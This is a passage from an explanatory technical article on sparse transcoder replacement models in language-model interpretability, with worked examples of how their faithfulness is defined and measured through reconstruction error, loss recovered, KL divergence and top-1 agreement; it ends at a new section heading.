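# Faithfulness of sparse transcoder replacement models and how to report its scope

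## What is a sparse transcoder replacement model?

A sparse transcoder replacement model is a copy of a trained neural network in which wide, sparsely active networks called transcoders replace some of the original components, usually the multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers of a language model. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain how trained networks compute their outputs, build these copies because they find transcoders easier to interpret than MLP layers. They study the copy to draw conclusions about the original, and whether those conclusions hold depends on how faithful the copy is. The copy can be either a full replacement model, which runs on any text without using the original, or a local replacement model, which is built for a single prompt and includes stored corrections.

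### Inside the original model

A transformer language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that might come next. It turns each token into a vector, the token's embedding, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, write each layer as two additions. For the vector $x^{\ell}$ at one token position on entering layer $\ell$,

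$$x_{\text{mid}}^{\ell} = x^{\ell} + \sum_{h} \text{attn}^{\ell,h}, \qquad x^{\ell+1} = x_{\text{mid}}^{\ell} + \text{MLP}^{\ell}(x_{\text{mid}}^{\ell}).$$

The first addition comes from the attention sublayer. Each of its heads, indexed by $h$, brings in information from the current and earlier token positions. The second comes from the MLP sublayer, which works on one position at a time. (Some model families, such as Pythia, run the two sublayers in parallel on the same input.) Because both sublayers add to the vector, its value at any depth is the embedding plus the outputs of all earlier sublayers. This running sum is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into one score per vocabulary token, called a logit, and turns the logits into probabilities.

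An attention head performs two separable operations. It computes an attention pattern, a set of weights that determine how much each earlier position contributes, and it applies a fixed linear map, the OV matrix, to the vectors it collects with those weights. The pattern depends nonlinearly on the text. Normalization is a second source of nonlinearity, because the transformer divides the stream vector by a measure of its size before each sublayer.

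The MLP is the third source, and the hardest to interpret. It multiplies its input by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each entry of the result, and multiplies by a second matrix. The neurons are the entries the nonlinear function produces. Many are polysemantic, meaning that they activate on several unrelated concepts. The usual explanation is superposition. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) define this as a network representing more features than it has dimensions, so that the directions for different features overlap. They add that neurons can also be polysemantic without any overlap, when separate feature directions don't line up with the neurons. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) point out in *circuit-tracer* that neuron activations are also rarely exactly zero, which makes it hard to tell when a neuron is taking part in a computation.

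### From reconstructing a state to imitating a step

One response is to look for directions in activation space that are easier to interpret than individual neurons. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network with one wide hidden layer, trained to reproduce an activation vector from the model while keeping most of its hidden units at zero. The few units active on a token serve as a description of the vector, and interpreters label each unit by looking at the texts that activate it most.

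An SAE describes the model's state at one point, but not how the model gets from one state to the next. Dunefsky et al. give an example. Suppose an experiment on one sentence shows that a feature for Polish surnames before an MLP helps activate a feature after it. The connection passes through many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, so its strength changes with the input. On another sentence, a feature for English surnames might activate the same later feature, or the Polish-surname feature might be active and have no effect. One experiment cannot show which of these happens, and averaging over many sentences hides what happened in any single one.

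A transcoder has the same architecture as an SAE, but it reads a component's input and predicts that component's output, so its features span the nonlinear step instead of sitting on one side of it. Dunefsky and colleagues show that this makes the direct contribution of an earlier-layer feature to a later-layer feature at the same token equal to the earlier feature's activation times the dot product of the direction it writes and the direction the later feature reads. Only the activation depends on the input, since the dot product is fixed by the weights.

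In a small test, the change of target did not make the features harder to understand. The same researchers examined 50 features of each kind from one layer of Pythia-410M, without knowing which kind each was, and judged 41 transcoder features and 38 SAE features interpretable.

### The per-layer transcoder

A per-layer transcoder imitates one MLP layer. Writing $x$ for the MLP's input, Dunefsky and colleagues define it by an encoder and a decoder:

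$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \text{TC}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Each entry of $z$ is the activation of one feature. The matching row of $W_{\text{enc}}$ is the direction the feature reads, and the matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction it writes. The prediction is therefore the sum of the active features' decoder directions, each weighted by its feature's activation, plus a constant. A transcoder usually has far more features than the residual stream has dimensions. For example, the Qwen-3 transcoders used in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) have 163,840 features per layer and read the MLP input after normalization.

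Training minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \|\text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x)\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1.$$

The first term is the squared error of the prediction. The second is the sum of the feature activations, which penalizes having many features active at once. The coefficient $\lambda$ weights the second term, so a larger value gives fewer active features and a worse imitation. Dunefsky and colleagues call the first term the "faithfulness loss". This is a narrow use of "faithfulness", because the loss covers only the output of a single layer on inputs taken from the original model.

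Other activation functions produce sparsity differently. JumpReLU passes a value through unchanged if it exceeds a threshold and otherwise returns zero. TopK keeps only the $k$ largest activations on each token, which fixes the number of active features and makes the penalty term unnecessary.

### Skip connections and cross-layer decoders

Sparsity limits what a transcoder can imitate. If 32 features are active, then for small changes in the input the transcoder acts as a linear map of rank at most 32, however wide the residual stream is. A ReLU MLP is also linear in the neighbourhood of most inputs, but the map there usually has a much higher rank. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, respond by adding a dense linear path alongside the sparse one:

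$$f(x) = W_2\,\text{TopK}(W_1 x + b_1) + W_{\text{skip}}\,x + b_2.$$

This is a skip transcoder. At the start of training, $W_2$ and $W_{\text{skip}}$ are zero and $b_2$ is the average MLP output, so the network begins as a constant function. Training then minimizes squared error alone, with $k$ set to 32, 64 or 128. Paulo and colleagues report lower reconstruction error without making the features harder to explain, and suggest that the features don't need to represent the linear part of the MLP because the skip path does. They leave the analysis of $W_{\text{skip}}$ to future work, and it is neither sparse nor labelled, so some of the improved accuracy comes from a part of the substitute that nobody has interpreted.

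A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) changes where features write. Similar features tend to appear in layer after layer, so a concept that persists through the network shows up as many separate units in a per-layer analysis. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, let a feature read the residual stream at one layer and contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones, with a separate decoder for each destination. With $x^{\ell}$ now standing for the stream that the features of layer $\ell$ read, their activations and the prediction for that layer's MLP output are

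$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\,x^{\ell}), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}.$$

The sum includes the features of layer $\ell$ itself. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026), which describes an open-source library for training CLTs, gives the sum over earlier layers only. Taken literally, that formula would predict only a constant for the first MLP's output.

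All layers of a CLT train together. The loss adds up the squared errors $\|\hat{y}^{\ell} - y^{\ell}\|^2$ over the layers, where $y^{\ell}$ is the true MLP output, and adds a sparsity penalty

$$\lambda \sum_{\ell}\sum_{i} \tanh\!\left(c\,\|W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell}\|\,a_i^{\ell}\right),$$

in which $W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell}$ joins all the decoder vectors of feature $i$ end to end. The tanh function levels off at 1, so the penalty comes closer to counting active features than to summing their sizes. Including the decoder's length stops the training from dodging the penalty by shrinking activations and enlarging decoders to match.

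A CLT has more parameters than a set of per-layer transcoders. The 18-layer research model that Ameisen and colleagues studied has 17 MLP layers, so a CLT for it has 153 decoder matrices, while a set of per-layer transcoders has 17. Their largest CLT for that model had 10 million features, and their largest for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, had 30 million. On the order of a hundred features are active at any one token position.

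### What the transcoders see in training

To train each of these designs, researchers run the original model on a large body of text, record each MLP's inputs and outputs, and fit the transcoders to those pairs. They often store the recordings on disk first. Draye and colleagues put the uncompressed recordings at about 20 terabytes for a CLT trained on the small Llama-3.2-1B model with 300 million tokens of text.

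A transcoder in layer 10 therefore always trains on the input that the original network delivers to layer 10, without any errors introduced by the transcoders of layers 1 to 9. The same holds for a CLT, whose layers are trained jointly to predict each MLP output, because every encoder still reads the original network's residual stream. The loss also contains no term for the model's final prediction. Draye and colleagues call reconstruction error a proxy for the replacement score, which measures how much of an output runs through features rather than errors. They found that training directly on that score gave unstable and noisy results.

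### The full replacement model

The full replacement model replaces every MLP with transcoders. Ameisen and colleagues, who call it the replacement model, describe its forward pass as the same as the original model's except at two points in each layer. The forward pass on one token sequence works as follows.

1. The model embeds the tokens as usual.
2. The attention heads of layer $\ell$ compute their patterns from the current residual stream and write their outputs to it. Normalization likewise uses the current stream.
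3. At the point where the MLP would read its input, the encoder for layer $\ell$ computes the feature activations.
4. At the point where the MLP would write its output, the transcoder's prediction goes into the stream instead. With a CLT, this prediction adds up contributions from features in layer $\ell$ and in all earlier layers.
5. After the last layer the original unembedding produces the logits.

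Attention and normalization are thus recomputed during the run, and nothing corrects the transcoders' errors. An error in layer 1 changes both what layer 2's attention heads attend to and the input to layer 2's transcoder. Ameisen and colleagues describe the transcoders' inputs in such a run as "off-distribution", because the transcoders were trained only on the original model's activations.

For example, suppose a residual stream has two coordinates, with normalization left out, and holds $(2, 1)$ when it reaches the MLP at some token. The MLP has two neurons and returns $(\tfrac{1}{2}\text{ReLU}(x_1),\, -\tfrac{1}{2}\text{ReLU}(x_2))$, which here is $(1, -0.5)$. In the original model, the stream therefore leaves the layer as $(3, 0.5)$. Now suppose the transcoder has one active feature, which reads the direction $(1, 0)$ with a bias of $-1$ and writes the direction $(0.8, -0.1)$. Its activation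 is $2 - 1 = 1$, so the transcoder predicts an MLP output of $(0.8, -0.1)$. In the full replacement model, the stream leaves the layer as $(2.8, 0.9)$, so the next layer receives a different input than it does in the original model on this token.

### The local replacement model

Such gaps can compound over many layers. With the largest CLT, the replacement for the 18-layer model had the same most likely next token as the original on only about half of a set of test prompts. To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a replacement model that is closer to the original. They first run the original model on the prompt and record its activations, and then make three changes.

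1. They substitute the transcoders for the MLP layers, as in the full replacement model.
2. They freeze every attention pattern and every normalization denominator at the value recorded in the original's run.
3. At each token position and each layer they add an error term, the true MLP output minus the transcoder's prediction, $e = y - \hat{y}$.

The error term is a constant vector added where the transcoder writes to the residual stream. There is one for each token at each MLP layer, so a prompt of 10 tokens in a model with 17 MLP layers has 170. The number is the same for a CLT, because only the summed prediction at each layer needs correcting. The attention heads keep their OV maps, so information still moves between positions, with fixed attention weights. The features also keep their activation functions.

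A local replacement model exactly reproduces the original model on the prompt for which it was built, however poor the transcoder's predictions are, because adding the stored error to the prediction gives the true output: $\hat{y} + (y - \hat{y}) = y$. The table below shows this for the two-coordinate layer from above, using two transcoders that have learned nothing about it. The last column applies the same stored error terms after the MLP's input has moved from $(2, 1)$ to $(3, 1)$, where the true MLP output is $(1.5, -0.5)$.

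| Transcoder | Prediction at (2, 1) | Stored error term | Prediction plus error | The same sum at (3, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One active feature, as above | (0.8, −0.1) | (0.2, −0.4) | (1, −0.5) | (1.8, −0.6) |
| Always returns zero | (0, 0) | (1, −0.5) | (1, −0.5) | (1, −0.5) |
| Always returns (5, 7) | (5, 7) | (−4, −7.5) | (1, −0.5) | (1, −0.5) |

All three sums equal the true output, $(1, -0.5)$. The first layer receives the same input as in the original model and, after correction, passes on the same output. The second layer therefore also receives the same input as in the original, and so on up to the logits. If the input changes, none of the three sums equals the true output, because the error terms were computed for the old input.

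The match is exact by construction, so it provides no evidence about the transcoder. Ameisen and colleagues compare the construction to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point but diverges from it elsewhere. They also warn that two models can produce the same outputs through different mechanisms.

The purpose of freezing the attention patterns and normalization denominators is to make the model linear between features. With these held constant, a feature's preactivation (its total input before its own activation function) is a linear function of the embeddings, the error terms and the activations of earlier features. The replacement model would match the original on the unchanged prompt even without freezing, because live attention would receive the original's activations and compute the same patterns.

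A local replacement model is also specific to its prompt. Its frozen values and error terms come from running the original model on that prompt, so each new prompt requires another run, as does each token added to the same prompt. *DifFRACT* (2026), a method for tracing circuits in diffusion models, fixes a denoising timestep as well as the prompt. A timestep is one stage in the gradual removal of noise by which these models generate their output.

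In the circuit-tracer software, a `ReplacementModel` is an object that bundles the original model with its transcoders for attribution or interventions. A result obtained with that object is therefore not necessarily about a full replacement model.

### Attribution graphs

Because the local replacement model is linear, each feature's preactivation can be split into separate contributions, which an attribution graph records. The graph's nodes are the active features at each token position, the embeddings of the prompt's tokens, the error terms, and the logits of likely next tokens. An edge from a source feature $s$ to a target $t$ has weight $a_s w_{s \to t}$, where $a_s$ is the source's activation and $w_{s \to t}$ sums over all linear paths from the directions that $s$ writes to the direction that $t$ reads. These paths run along the residual stream and through the OV maps of the frozen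 attention heads, but not through other features. Apart from biases, the weights of the edges into a feature sum to its preactivation.

In the two-coordinate example, suppose a feature in the next layer reads the direction $(1, 2)$ and the attention heads in between add nothing to the stream. The stream before the MLP contributes $2 + 2 = 4$ to the later feature's input, the active transcoder feature contributes $0.8 - 0.2 = 0.6$, and the error term contributes $0.2 - 0.8 = -0.6$. The total is 4, as in the original model, where the stream $(3, 0.5)$ gives $3 + 1 = 4$. The transcoder feature appears to increase the later feature's input, but the unexplained error term cancels that increase.

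Researchers use an attribution graph to trace which features led to a particular output on a particular prompt. This gives them a hypothesis that they can test by changing those features in the original model. For example, Hanna and Ameisen concluded from such graphs that Qwen-3 14B, given "Someone who handles financial records is", activates features for "accountant" that lead it to write "an" instead of "a".

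Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges, so users prune it. The default settings used by Ameisen and colleagues typically cut the number of nodes tenfold and reduce the behaviour explained by about 20%.

Even before pruning, the graph doesn't show what produced the errors or why attention heads attended to particular tokens. Error nodes have no incoming edges, so an explanation can't be traced back past one, and Hanna and colleagues caution that a graph which draws much of its flow from error nodes may miss important mechanisms. Because the attention patterns are frozen, the edges show what information moved from one token to another but not why the heads attended to the source token. A feature that mainly redirects attention can therefore appear to have almost no effect. In one of Ameisen and colleagues' examples, the model completes the acronym of "The National Digital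 Analytics Group", and the word "National" has hardly any influence in the graph. They suspect that it acts mainly through the attention patterns.

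## What does faithfulness mean here, and which numbers measure it?

Researchers use "faithful" for at least four different claims about a transcoder or about the replacement model that contains it:

1. The transcoder reconstructs the layer. Given the input that the original MLP receives, it predicts nearly the same output vector.
2. The replacement model agrees with the original on outputs. Given the same text, the two assign similar probabilities to the next token.
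3. The two models respond alike to interventions. If a researcher makes the same change inside both, such as removing a direction from the residual stream, their outputs shift by similar amounts.
4. The replacement model computes by the same steps. It calculates the same intermediate quantities as the original, in the same order. This is mechanistic faithfulness.

A single paper may use "faithfulness" in more than one of these senses. Dunefsky and colleagues use "faithfulness loss" for a measure of reconstruction, but they also use "faithfulness" for a measure of outputs, the rise in next-token loss when a transcoder replaces one MLP. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) calls these two senses "reconstruction" and "replacement". It counts the replacement score of an attribution graph as a measure of reconstruction, despite the score's name. *Understanding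 AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, lists reconstruction error and recovered loss under "completeness". It reserves "attribution faithfulness" for whether a method's scores match the measured effects of interventions.

### Why one claim does not guarantee the next

A transcoder can reconstruct an MLP's output accurately and still change the model's predictions, because later layers may depend on only a small part of that output. Suppose the output has two coordinates that vary independently across tokens, with variances 99 and 1, and the later layers use only the second to predict the next token. A transcoder that copies the first coordinate and always returns the average of the second leaves only 1% of the variance unexplained, but it removes all the information the later layers use. If the transcoder instead copies the second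 coordinate and returns the average of the first, it leaves 99% unexplained, yet the replacement model's predictions match the original's exactly.

A replacement model can match the original model's predictions and still respond differently to interventions. Suppose two directions in the residual stream, $p$ and $q$, carry the same value on all ordinary text. The original MLP copies the value along $p$ to its output, while the transcoder copies the value along $q$, so the two models make the same predictions on every test set of ordinary text. If a researcher sets the value along $p$ to zero in both models, the MLP's output drops to zero but the transcoder's output doesn't change.

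Matching responses to interventions also don't guarantee that the two models take the same steps, because the interventions may never touch the step where the models differ. Suppose the original model adds $a$ and $b$ in one layer and adds $c$ to the result in a later layer, while the replacement adds all three at once. Changing $a$, $b$ or $c$ has the same effect in both models. Only overwriting the intermediate sum $a + b$ reveals the difference, because the replacement never computes that sum. A cross-layer transcoder trained on a small hand-built network learned a shortcut of this kind.

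The four claims aren't strictly ordered by strength either. A replacement that adds $a$ and $b$ and then $c$, but makes each sum 5% too small, follows the original's steps and still gives the wrong number. So even with evidence for mechanistic faithfulness, we still need to measure outputs.

### Do the steps matter if the predictions are right?

Some researchers do not worry about a replacement model merely because it reaches the right outputs by different steps. In an online discussion of the shortcut just mentioned, one commenter cared about unfaithfulness only where it leads an explanation to mispredict the model's behaviour on inputs unlike those already tested. The small network had received only +1 and −1 as inputs, so the commenter proposed giving both models other numbers and checking whether their outputs diverged. Another asked whether the missing step mattered at all, given that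 a single layer can compute the same function.

The researchers who trained the transcoder agreed that a faithful replacement should behave like the original on new data, but they did not think this was sufficient, because they saw a transcoder's purpose as showing how the original solved its task. Two models could both multiply any pair of numbers correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by the written method taught in school. Their answers would always match, but a description of how one works would be wrong for the other.

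The two positions are close in practice. The researchers want to know the steps partly because a model that looks up memorized answers may fail on new inputs where a model that calculates would succeed. That is also a concern about prediction, and the commenter's test addresses it. The positions differ only in cases like the multiplication example, where two methods give the same answer on every input. In those cases, knowing which method the model uses doesn't help to forecast its answers, but it is necessary for editing an intermediate result or checking whether the model's written reasoning describes the calculation it performed. Those uses require tests that intervene on the intermediate quantities, because new inputs can't distinguish the two methods.

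### Faithfulness relative to interventions and a tolerance

Responses can match for one kind of intervention and not for another, and they rarely match exactly. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, build both facts into a definition. It concerns attributions, which are rules that give each input token or concept a score for its contribution to an output. An attribution is faithful with respect to a model, a family of interventions and a tolerance $\xi$ if it meets two conditions. They call the first agreement: the scores predict the effects of the interventions to within $\xi$. For the logit $\ell_y$ of an output token $y$, they write this as

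$$|\Delta \ell_y - \hat{\Delta} \ell_y| \le \xi,$$

where $\Delta \ell_y$ is the change that a researcher observes after running the intervention and $\hat{\Delta} \ell_y$ is the change that the scores imply beforehand. If the scores imply that masking a word will lower a logit by 2.0, and the logit in fact falls by 1.7, the attribution passes with a tolerance of 0.5 and fails with a tolerance of 0.1.

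The other condition, validity, requires interventions to put the model in states its training covered. Masking a word is valid for a model trained on masked text. Madsen and colleagues ask that edits to an internal concept keep its value within the range it takes in practice. Otherwise, the observed effect may reflect how the model extrapolates to strange inputs rather than how it normally works.

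Madsen and colleagues wrote the definition for models trained from the start to be interpretable, and they use it to argue against tools that explain a model after training. To apply it to a replacement model, one can define $\hat{\Delta} \ell_y$ as the change in the replacement model's logit under the matching intervention. The claim "this replacement model is faithful" then has no definite meaning unless it specifies the interventions and the tolerance.

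Validity is harder to carry over because there are two sets of weights. A state may fall within the original model's training distribution but outside that of a transcoder trained on less text. Validity can also conflict with the need for informative tests. In the example of the directions $p$ and $q$, only an intervention that gives them different values can show which one a model reads, but their values never differ in ordinary text. Madsen and colleagues' range rule would permit that intervention if the new value of $p$ is one that $p$ often takes. A stricter rule that considered $p$ and $q$ jointly would forbid it, leaving the difference between the two models undetected.

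To put a number on agreement over many interventions, Barez and colleagues start from a measure of behaviour $M$, such as the logit of one token. The effect of a set of components $S$ on input $x$ is

$$s(S,x) = M(f(x)) - M(f(x_{[S \leftarrow \tilde{h}_S]})),$$

where $f$ is the model and $\tilde{h}_S$ stands for the reference activations that replace those of $S$. If $a(S,x)$ is the effect that a method predicts, one can report either the correlation between $a$ and $s$ across inputs or the average size of the difference, $\mathbb{E}\,|a(S,x) - s(S,x)|$. The two can disagree. If a replacement model predicts effects of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 and the original shows effects of 1, 2 and 3, the correlation is a perfect 1, but the average error is 1.8. A high correlation is enough to rank components by importance. To forecast what an intervention will do, a researcher also needs a small error.

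A replacement model could satisfy all four claims and still have misleading feature labels, because agreement about effects doesn't show what a feature means. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a variable labelled "sports" that also carries information about gender. Its score may correctly predict the effect of changing it, even though the label omits gender.

### Fraction of variance unexplained

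The usual measure of reconstruction is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU). With $y$ for the true MLP output on a token, $\hat{y}$ for the transcoder's prediction and $\bar{y}$ for the average of $y$ over the test tokens,

$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|y - \hat{y}\|_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|y - \bar{y}\|_2^2}.$$

An FVU of 0 means perfect reconstruction. A transcoder that always returns the average output scores 1, and a worse one scores above 1.

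A very high FVU can indicate a simple mistake, such as using the wrong activation function. Shabalin and Piotrowski used a public Llama 3.2 1B transcoder whose release did not state its activation function. They measured an FVU of 0.99 with ReLU and 0.15 with TopK, and concluded that the transcoder used TopK.

The same transcoder can have very different scores on different text because the denominator depends on the test tokens. The table gives the errors of the previous section's one-feature transcoder on three inputs to its two-coordinate MLP.

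| MLP input | True output | Transcoder's prediction | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | (1, −0.5) | (0.8, −0.1) | 0.20 |
| (3, 1) | (1.5, −0.5) | (1.6, −0.2) | 0.10 |
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 |

On the inputs $(2, 1)$ and $(3, 1)$ alone, the FVU is 2.4, because the two true outputs are so close together that their average predicts them better than the transcoder does. Adding $(0, 0)$ spreads out the true outputs and lowers the FVU to 0.225, even though the transcoder's errors on the other two inputs stay the same.

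FVU also depends on whether a researcher computes it on the layer's inputs in the original model or in a full replacement model, and a good score on the first set of inputs may not hold on the second. In either case, FVU weights each direction of the output by how much it varies, whether or not later layers use it.

### Loss increase and loss recovered

Output measures compare what the models predict at the end. The simplest uses the next-token loss, which for a text of $N$ tokens is

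$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1}).$$

The loss is low when the model gives high probability to the tokens that follow. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. The loss increase is $\mathcal{L}_{\text{replaced}} - \mathcal{L}_{\text{original}}$. Dunefsky and colleagues measured it on 3.2 million tokens of web text for transcoders in GPT-2 small and two Pythia models, replacing one MLP at a time and leaving the rest of the network intact. Their results therefore don't cover a full replacement model, which could do much worse.

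A loss increase of 0.2 nats is hard to judge without knowing how much the replaced part contributes. Loss recovered puts it on a scale between the original model and a model in which that part does nothing useful. In the form that Barez and colleagues give,

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{\mathcal{L}_{\text{replaced}} - \mathcal{L}_{\text{ablated}}}{\mathcal{L}_{\text{original}} - \mathcal{L}_{\text{ablated}}}.$$

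The ablated loss is the model's loss when the component's true output is swapped for zeros, its average output, or random noise with matching statistics. A score of 1 means the replacement is as good as the original, and 0 means it is no better than the ablation.

The choice of ablation can strongly affect the score, because an ablation that raises the loss more gives the same transcoder a higher score. Suppose the original loss is 3.0 and the loss with the transcoder is 3.2. If setting the component's output to zero raises the loss to 5.0, the transcoder recovers $(5.0 - 3.2)/(5.0 - 3.0) = 0.9$ of the loss. If setting the output to its average raises the loss only to 3.4, the same transcoder recovers $(3.4 - 3.2)/(3.4 - 3.0) = 0.5$.

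Barez and colleagues point out that the score also has no upper or lower limit. If the ablated loss were 3.1, the replacement in this example would score −1, and a replacement with a lower loss than the original would score above 1. They suggest a bounded version. Reporting the three losses also solves the problem, since readers can then compute whichever ratio they want. Dunefsky and colleagues did much the same when they showed their transcoders' losses alongside those of the unmodified model and of a model with the MLP replaced by its average output.

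Even a loss increase of zero doesn't show that two models agree, because loss measures how well each model predicts the text, and a better prediction at one position can cancel a worse one at another. Suppose the original gives the correct token a probability of 0.8 at one position and 0.2 at another, and the replacement gives it 0.2 and 0.8. Their average losses are identical, although they disagree strongly at both positions.

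### KL divergence and top-1 agreement

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the two models' predictions directly. If the original gives token $v$ the probability $P(v)$ and the replacement gives it $Q(v)$, then

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_{v} P(v) \log \frac{P(v)}{Q(v)},$$

with the sum running over the whole vocabulary. Researchers average this over token positions. The result is 0 only if the two sets of probabilities are identical, so disagreements can't cancel. In the example with 0.8 and 0.2, if the remaining probability goes to a single other token, the average KL divergence is about 0.83 nats.

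The expected loss increase equals the average KL divergence on text sampled from the original model. The two can differ on human-written text, where the replacement may predict the next word better than the original does.

Top-1 agreement is the share of positions at which both models have the same most likely token. It is easier to picture than a number of nats, but it depends only on which token comes first. The table compares two possible replacements with an original that assigns probabilities of 0.48, 0.46 and 0.06 to tokens A, B and C.

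| Model | Probabilities of A, B, C | Same top token? | KL from the original (nats) | Loss if A comes next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.48, 0.46, 0.06 | – | 0 | 0.73 |
| Near tie reversed | 0.46, 0.48, 0.06 | No | 0.0009 | 0.78 |
| Overconfident | 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 | Yes | 0.73 | 0.11 |

The replacement that reverses the near tie fails on top-1 agreement, although its probabilities are almost the same as the original's. The overconfident replacement passes, although it gives B almost no probability and the original gives B nearly as much as A. If the next token is A, the overconfident replacement also has the lowest loss of the three.

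Which error matters more depends on how people generate text from the model. If they always take the most likely token, reversing a near tie changes the text but overconfidence does not. If they sample from the model's probabilities, the overconfident replacement will produce noticeably different text, while the one that reverses a near tie will be hard to distinguish from the original.

KL divergence isn't symmetric, so a report has to give the direction. For the overconfident replacement, it is 0.73 nats with the original as $P$ and about 0.45 with the two models swapped. An average also doesn't show how the disagreement is distributed across positions. A mean of 0.01 nats could come from a divergence of 0.01 nats at every position, or from 1 nat at one position in a hundred and zero at the rest.

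An average over general text may also be a poor measure of faithfulness on one particular task. Dunefsky and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", where only later years make sense. They scored the model by the difference in probability between valid and invalid years, then replaced the MLP that contributes much of the model's performance on this task with a transcoder. A handful of the transcoder's features recovered most of the original score, but even the full transcoder did not recover all of it. One feature, which raised the logits of all years about equally, made the score markedly worse. A task score like this is more direct evidence for a claim about the task than the average loss is, but it measures only the outputs the researchers chose to compare.

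### When KL divergence and FVU rank substitutes differently

Shabalin and Piotrowski compared transcoders with a much simpler substitute, the original MLP with only its most active neurons kept on each token. They found that, in real language models, the substitute with the better KL divergence can have the worse FVU.

Shabalin and Piotrowski studied models with gated MLPs, which multiply the input by two matrices and pass one of the results through a nonlinear function. Each neuron's activation is the product of its two resulting values, and it can be strongly positive or negative. In each layer, they kept the $k$ activations largest in absolute value and set the others to zero, with $k$ equal to 32, 64 or 128. An MLP in Gemma 3 4B, one of Google's open models, has 10,240 neurons, so a $k$ of 64 keeps about 0.6% of them. The two public sets of transcoders they examined for this model average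 47 and 154 active features per token, measured two-thirds of the way through the network.

Without further training, the pruned neurons did badly on both measures, with high KL divergence and an FVU above 1. This agrees with Ameisen and colleagues, who found earlier that neurons do worse than transcoders on both. Shabalin and Piotrowski attribute the high FVU partly to the fact that Gemma 3 normalizes the MLP's output before adding it to the residual stream.

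They then added a trained linear map. If $y_k$ is the output of the pruned MLP, the corrected output is

$$\hat{y} = W_{\text{recon}}\, y_k + b,$$

where $W_{\text{recon}}$ starts as the identity matrix. Training ran for 10,000 steps on sequences of 128 tokens from FineWeb, a collection of web text, and minimized each layer's FVU together with the KL divergence from the original model's predictions. They evaluated the neurons and the transcoders in the same way on 200 batches of FineWeb, leaving out the first two positions of each sequence.

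With this correction, the pruned neurons' KL divergence fell below the transcoders' on Gemma 3 4B, but their FVU remained substantially higher. Shabalin and Piotrowski report the same pattern across other models. They plot KL divergence and FVU against L0, so the result is an ordering of the two methods at similar sparsity rather than a single pair of scores.

Two richer corrections lowered the FVU further but did not improve KL divergence. One adds a linear path from the layer's input, like the one in a skip transcoder, and the other adds both that path and an extra trained output vector for each active neuron. According to the paper's appendix, the transcoders' FVU lies between that of neurons with the linear map alone and that of neurons with the linear map and the skip path. By that account, adding the skip path to the neurons removes the transcoders' advantage in reconstruction. The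 main text makes the weaker claim that the extra terms close some of the gap.

Anyone choosing a substitute by FVU would have chosen the one whose predictions were further from the original's, so neither measure can replace the other. This can happen because a substitute can lose much of the output's variance and still keep the part that affects the next token, as in the earlier example with variances 99 and 1.

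Shabalin and Piotrowski go further and conclude that some of the structure transcoders capture is irrelevant to the model's behaviour. The evidence for this is weaker, because the comparison favours the neurons in two ways. The linear map was trained directly on KL divergence, the measure used in the comparison, whereas transcoders are usually trained only for sparsity and accurate prediction of MLP outputs. The map was also trained on the same kind of text used in the evaluation. Giving the transcoders the same correction, trained in the same way, would show how much of the difference comes from the neurons and how much from training on KL divergence.

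The linear map limits what the training could add. Applying $W_{\text{recon}}$ after the MLP's output matrix gives each neuron a new output direction, but it can't change which neurons are active or make a neuron respond to anything new. The information that brings the predictions close to the original's must therefore already be present in the few neurons that remain. However, the map is a dense matrix with about 6.6 million entries per layer in Gemma 3 4B, and nobody has interpreted them.

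An average over web text is also a poor guide to structure that matters only rarely. In another test, Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for units that detect 1,500 common word pairs, such as "social security". On Gemma 3 4B, the text that most strongly activated the selected transcoder feature contained the right pair in 75.6% of cases, compared with 0.0% for the selected neurons. Each pair is very rare in text overall, so a substitute could handle many of them badly with little effect on its average KL divergence. However, the test doesn't show whether the original model uses these pairs, and Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure how far it represents such features. The transcoder results also depended heavily on the training method. On Qwen 3 4B, the share of correct pairs was 21.7% for one method and 2.6% for another.

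Lower KL divergence on ordinary text does not show that the pruned neurons respond to interventions as the full MLP does. Shabalin and Piotrowski value close predictions partly because they want a change to the replacement model to have the same effect as a change to the original. Their tests of the layer's internal computation compare only local derivatives, which describe the response to very small input changes. They say they did not test larger interventions.

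## How does faithfulness change when more of the network is replaced?

In tests on small language models, replacing one MLP with a transcoder raised the loss by less than 2%. Replacing every MLP in an 18-layer model changed the most likely next token on half of the test prompts. Errors add up across layers, and each error also changes the inputs to every later layer. A good result for one layer is therefore weak evidence that a full replacement model is faithful.

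### One layer at a time

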